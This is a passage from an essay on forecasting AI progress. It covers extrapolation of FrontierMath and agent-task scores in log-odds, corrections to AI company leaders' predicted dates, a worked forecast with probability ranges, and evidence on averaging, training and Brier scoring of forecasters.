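He also deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today the omission could easily make them too low. A forecaster can add the missing evidence with Bayes' rule. To go from 8% to 50%, she must think that everything she has learned about AI since 2021 was about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. That claim is strong but not absurd, and writing it down helps her notice if she has counted the same evidence twice.

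### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation uses the evidence of recent progress that base rates leave out. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest group of problems, is a good test of it. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the tier with 50 problems, and 48% in May 2026. A forecaster in May could have predicted the September score in two simple ways:

- On a straight line, the score had risen by 4.3 percentage points a month, so four more months would bring it to about 65%.
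- In log-odds, it had risen from −2.94 to −0.08, or 0.29 a month, so four more months would bring it to 1.07, which is about 74%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Both forecasts were much too low, though the one using log-odds came closer. Log-odds are usually better for scores, because a straight line eventually passes 100% and makes early gains look too small. Todd says he underestimated early gains in early 2025, when he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.

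The miss also shows that two scores give a direction but not the likely size of the error. The same method would have predicted Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score almost exactly. A forecaster could test the method on many old benchmarks and use the typical error to set a range. She would still have to choose which years to extend. This is another choice of reference class, and Todd got it wrong in early 2025.

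At the pace of the previous ten months, AI would have reached 97.6% around June 2027. But the September score came from a different set of problems, so we can't conclude that progress more than tripled in speed. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. A model gets no credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so errors may have held down the earlier scores.

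Suppose a third of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right for this reason. On the sound problems, the scores would have been 7.5% in July and 72% in May, and extending them in log-odds gives 91% for September. If the share were 42%, the forecast would be 96%, and there would be almost no surprise left. The true share may be much smaller, since the 42% covers all of FrontierMath and some errors may not have affected any scores. Dropping problems may also have made the set easier or harder. We therefore can't tell from the two scores how much of the jump came from better AI, but running May's best model on the corrected set would help.

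On such a small test, a single problem can also substantially change the log-odds of a score near 100%. If Astra had missed one more problem, its log-odds would have been about 0.7 lower, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress at the earlier pace.

### Correcting a company leader's dates

A forecaster can also correct for who made the prediction. Todd's rule turns a company leader's "six months" into six to 18 months. The best-known claim to test it on is Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code in "three to six months", according to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). Applied to the six-month estimate, Todd's rule gives September 2025 to September 2026.

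About seven months after the claim, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it wasn't yet true even within Anthropic. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". That would mean the claim came true at Anthropic within ten months, well within Todd's range. But Anthropic's own figure for May was only "over 80%" of merged code, which is hard to reconcile with Cherny's. For Anthropic alone, the rule works if Cherny was right but may have failed otherwise. There is no sign that the claim came true in time for all the world's code. Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to mock it, but judged that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too simplistic.

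In January 2026, Amodei said AI might be "six to twelve months away" from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, according to Sengupta's *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction*. We can apply Todd's rule to the 12-month end of this claim in two ways. If leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, AI would reach this point between January 2027 and January 2028. If they take up to three times as long as predicted, the range extends to January 2029. Both versions give the same range for a six-month claim, so we can't tell from Todd's rule which is right for longer ones.

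Amodei's account of his record slightly favours the wider range. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says AI has advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A delay of two years would also mean January 2029. But he was recalling his past expectations, and nobody has scored them.

Todd's rule is much less useful for human-level AI. It comes from an 18-month period. Any prediction that took longer to come true was still open when he wrote, so the rule's upper limit of 18 months may partly reflect when he stopped looking. A forecaster can avoid this by recording each open prediction as "at least this late so far" instead of leaving it out.

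An 18-month record also contains no case of human-level AI arriving, whether earlier or later than forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Tripling that wait would give a date around 2031, but the correction comes from claims about code and benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that powerful AI will arrive then. As Ford's missed forecast of driverless cars shows, forecasts of adoption need a separate correction, because adoption doesn't depend only on the company that makes the technology.

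### A worked forecast

A forecast that anyone can judge needs a number, a date and a source that will settle it. Wording matters even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift survey dates for AGI by ten to 15 years. Amodei's claim about software engineers is hard to judge because people can disagree about what "most" of their work is. OpenAI's records allow a narrower claim about real work:

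*In OpenAI's figures for October 2027, AI agents will finish at least 70% of research tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, without human help.*

If OpenAI publishes no comparable figure by the end of January 2028, the forecast is void. This rule is imperfect because a company may be less willing to publish disappointing results.

The closest comparison for a forecast is the recent record of the same measure. The success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, or by 0.18 log-odds a month. Another 12 months at that pace would bring it to 83%. If 10–20% of the tasks are impossible because of unclear requests or broken tools, the same method gives 72–78%. Past predictions about AI in practical use were also usually too optimistic, which suggests a still lower figure.

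The claim comes true if agents improve at two-thirds of their recent pace or faster. The three main camps would expect different paces. Someone who agrees with Marcus might expect progress to slow sharply once agents master familiar kinds of task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than test results. He also mentions a chart in which Todd estimates, from Anthropic's capability index, that the best models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Someone who trusts that estimate would expect agents to handle half a day's research fairly soon.

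None of the three has made this forecast, so the paces in the table below are only a guess at what their views imply. The ranges assume that year-ahead forecasts typically miss by about 0.8 log-odds (one standard deviation), which is far more than the miss on ARC-AGI-3 and far less than the miss on FrontierMath Tier 4.

| View | Pace compared with March–October 2026 | Median for October 2027 | 80% range | Chance of 70% or more |
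|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is overrated | One-third | 53% | 29–76% | 18% |
| Real work lags behind tests | Half | 62% | 37–82% | 32% |
| Progress is underrated | The same | 83% | 64–93% | 82% |

A forecaster who finds the three views equally believable would average the last column and give the claim a 44% chance.

She should also decide now what would change her mind, so that it is harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Suppose OpenAI publishes a figure for April 2027. The slowest of the three paces would bring the success rate to 44% by then, and the fastest to 62%. If the published figure is 60%, she should give more weight to the fastest pace and start from a higher level, which together raise her forecast to about 68%. If it is 45%, her forecast should fall to about 23%.

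Triggers like these need to be worded as carefully as the forecast itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. AI agents arguably did this on METR's MirrorCode benchmark in April 2026, but they were rewriting existing programs, and it's unclear from the trigger's wording whether that counts.

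Asking people about hypothetical results can also show which ones would change their forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants supposed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so that result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. Beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The exact figures mean little with only 18 participants, but forecasters could easily copy the method.

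When OpenAI's figures for October 2027 come out, the forecaster can calculate her Brier score. If the claim comes true, the score, where lower is better, is 0.03 for the person who said 82%, 0.31 for the one who said 44%, and 0.67 for the one who said 18%. One outcome can't show who understands AI better, because an event with an 18% chance still happens about one time in six. To judge that, she would need dozens of claims that don't all depend on the same model or company.

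### Averaging, training and scoring

Averaging several people's forecasts is one of the simplest ways to improve them, and part of the benefit is mathematically guaranteed. The Brier score of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.39. Their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36, which is lower by the variance of about 0.03.

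The average forecast therefore always does at least as well as a forecaster picked at random. It can still do worse than the best individual, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all three people had been 20 points too low, their average would be 20 points too low as well. This happened with the MATH benchmark, where a large pool of forecasters and a smaller group with a strong record both predicted scores that were far too low.

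The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began funding in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes and average several estimates. They forecast more accurately than untrained volunteers, and people who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, in teams together. They stayed well ahead the following year, so their first-year scores had reflected skill as well as luck.

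But most of the tournament's questions were about political and economic events no more than about a year away. Forecasters got their results quickly and could apply what they learned to similar questions. Someone who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 may have to wait 24 years for a score, and because it can first arrive only once, they can't use the result to forecast it better. Averaging forecasts may also help less with such questions, because many forecasters rely on the same few trends and reports.

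Forecasters can score predictions about the steps towards human-level AI, but people who agree about a step may still disagree about its consequences. METR's pilot study also included questions about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate for each of these effects was over 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap between them did not close.
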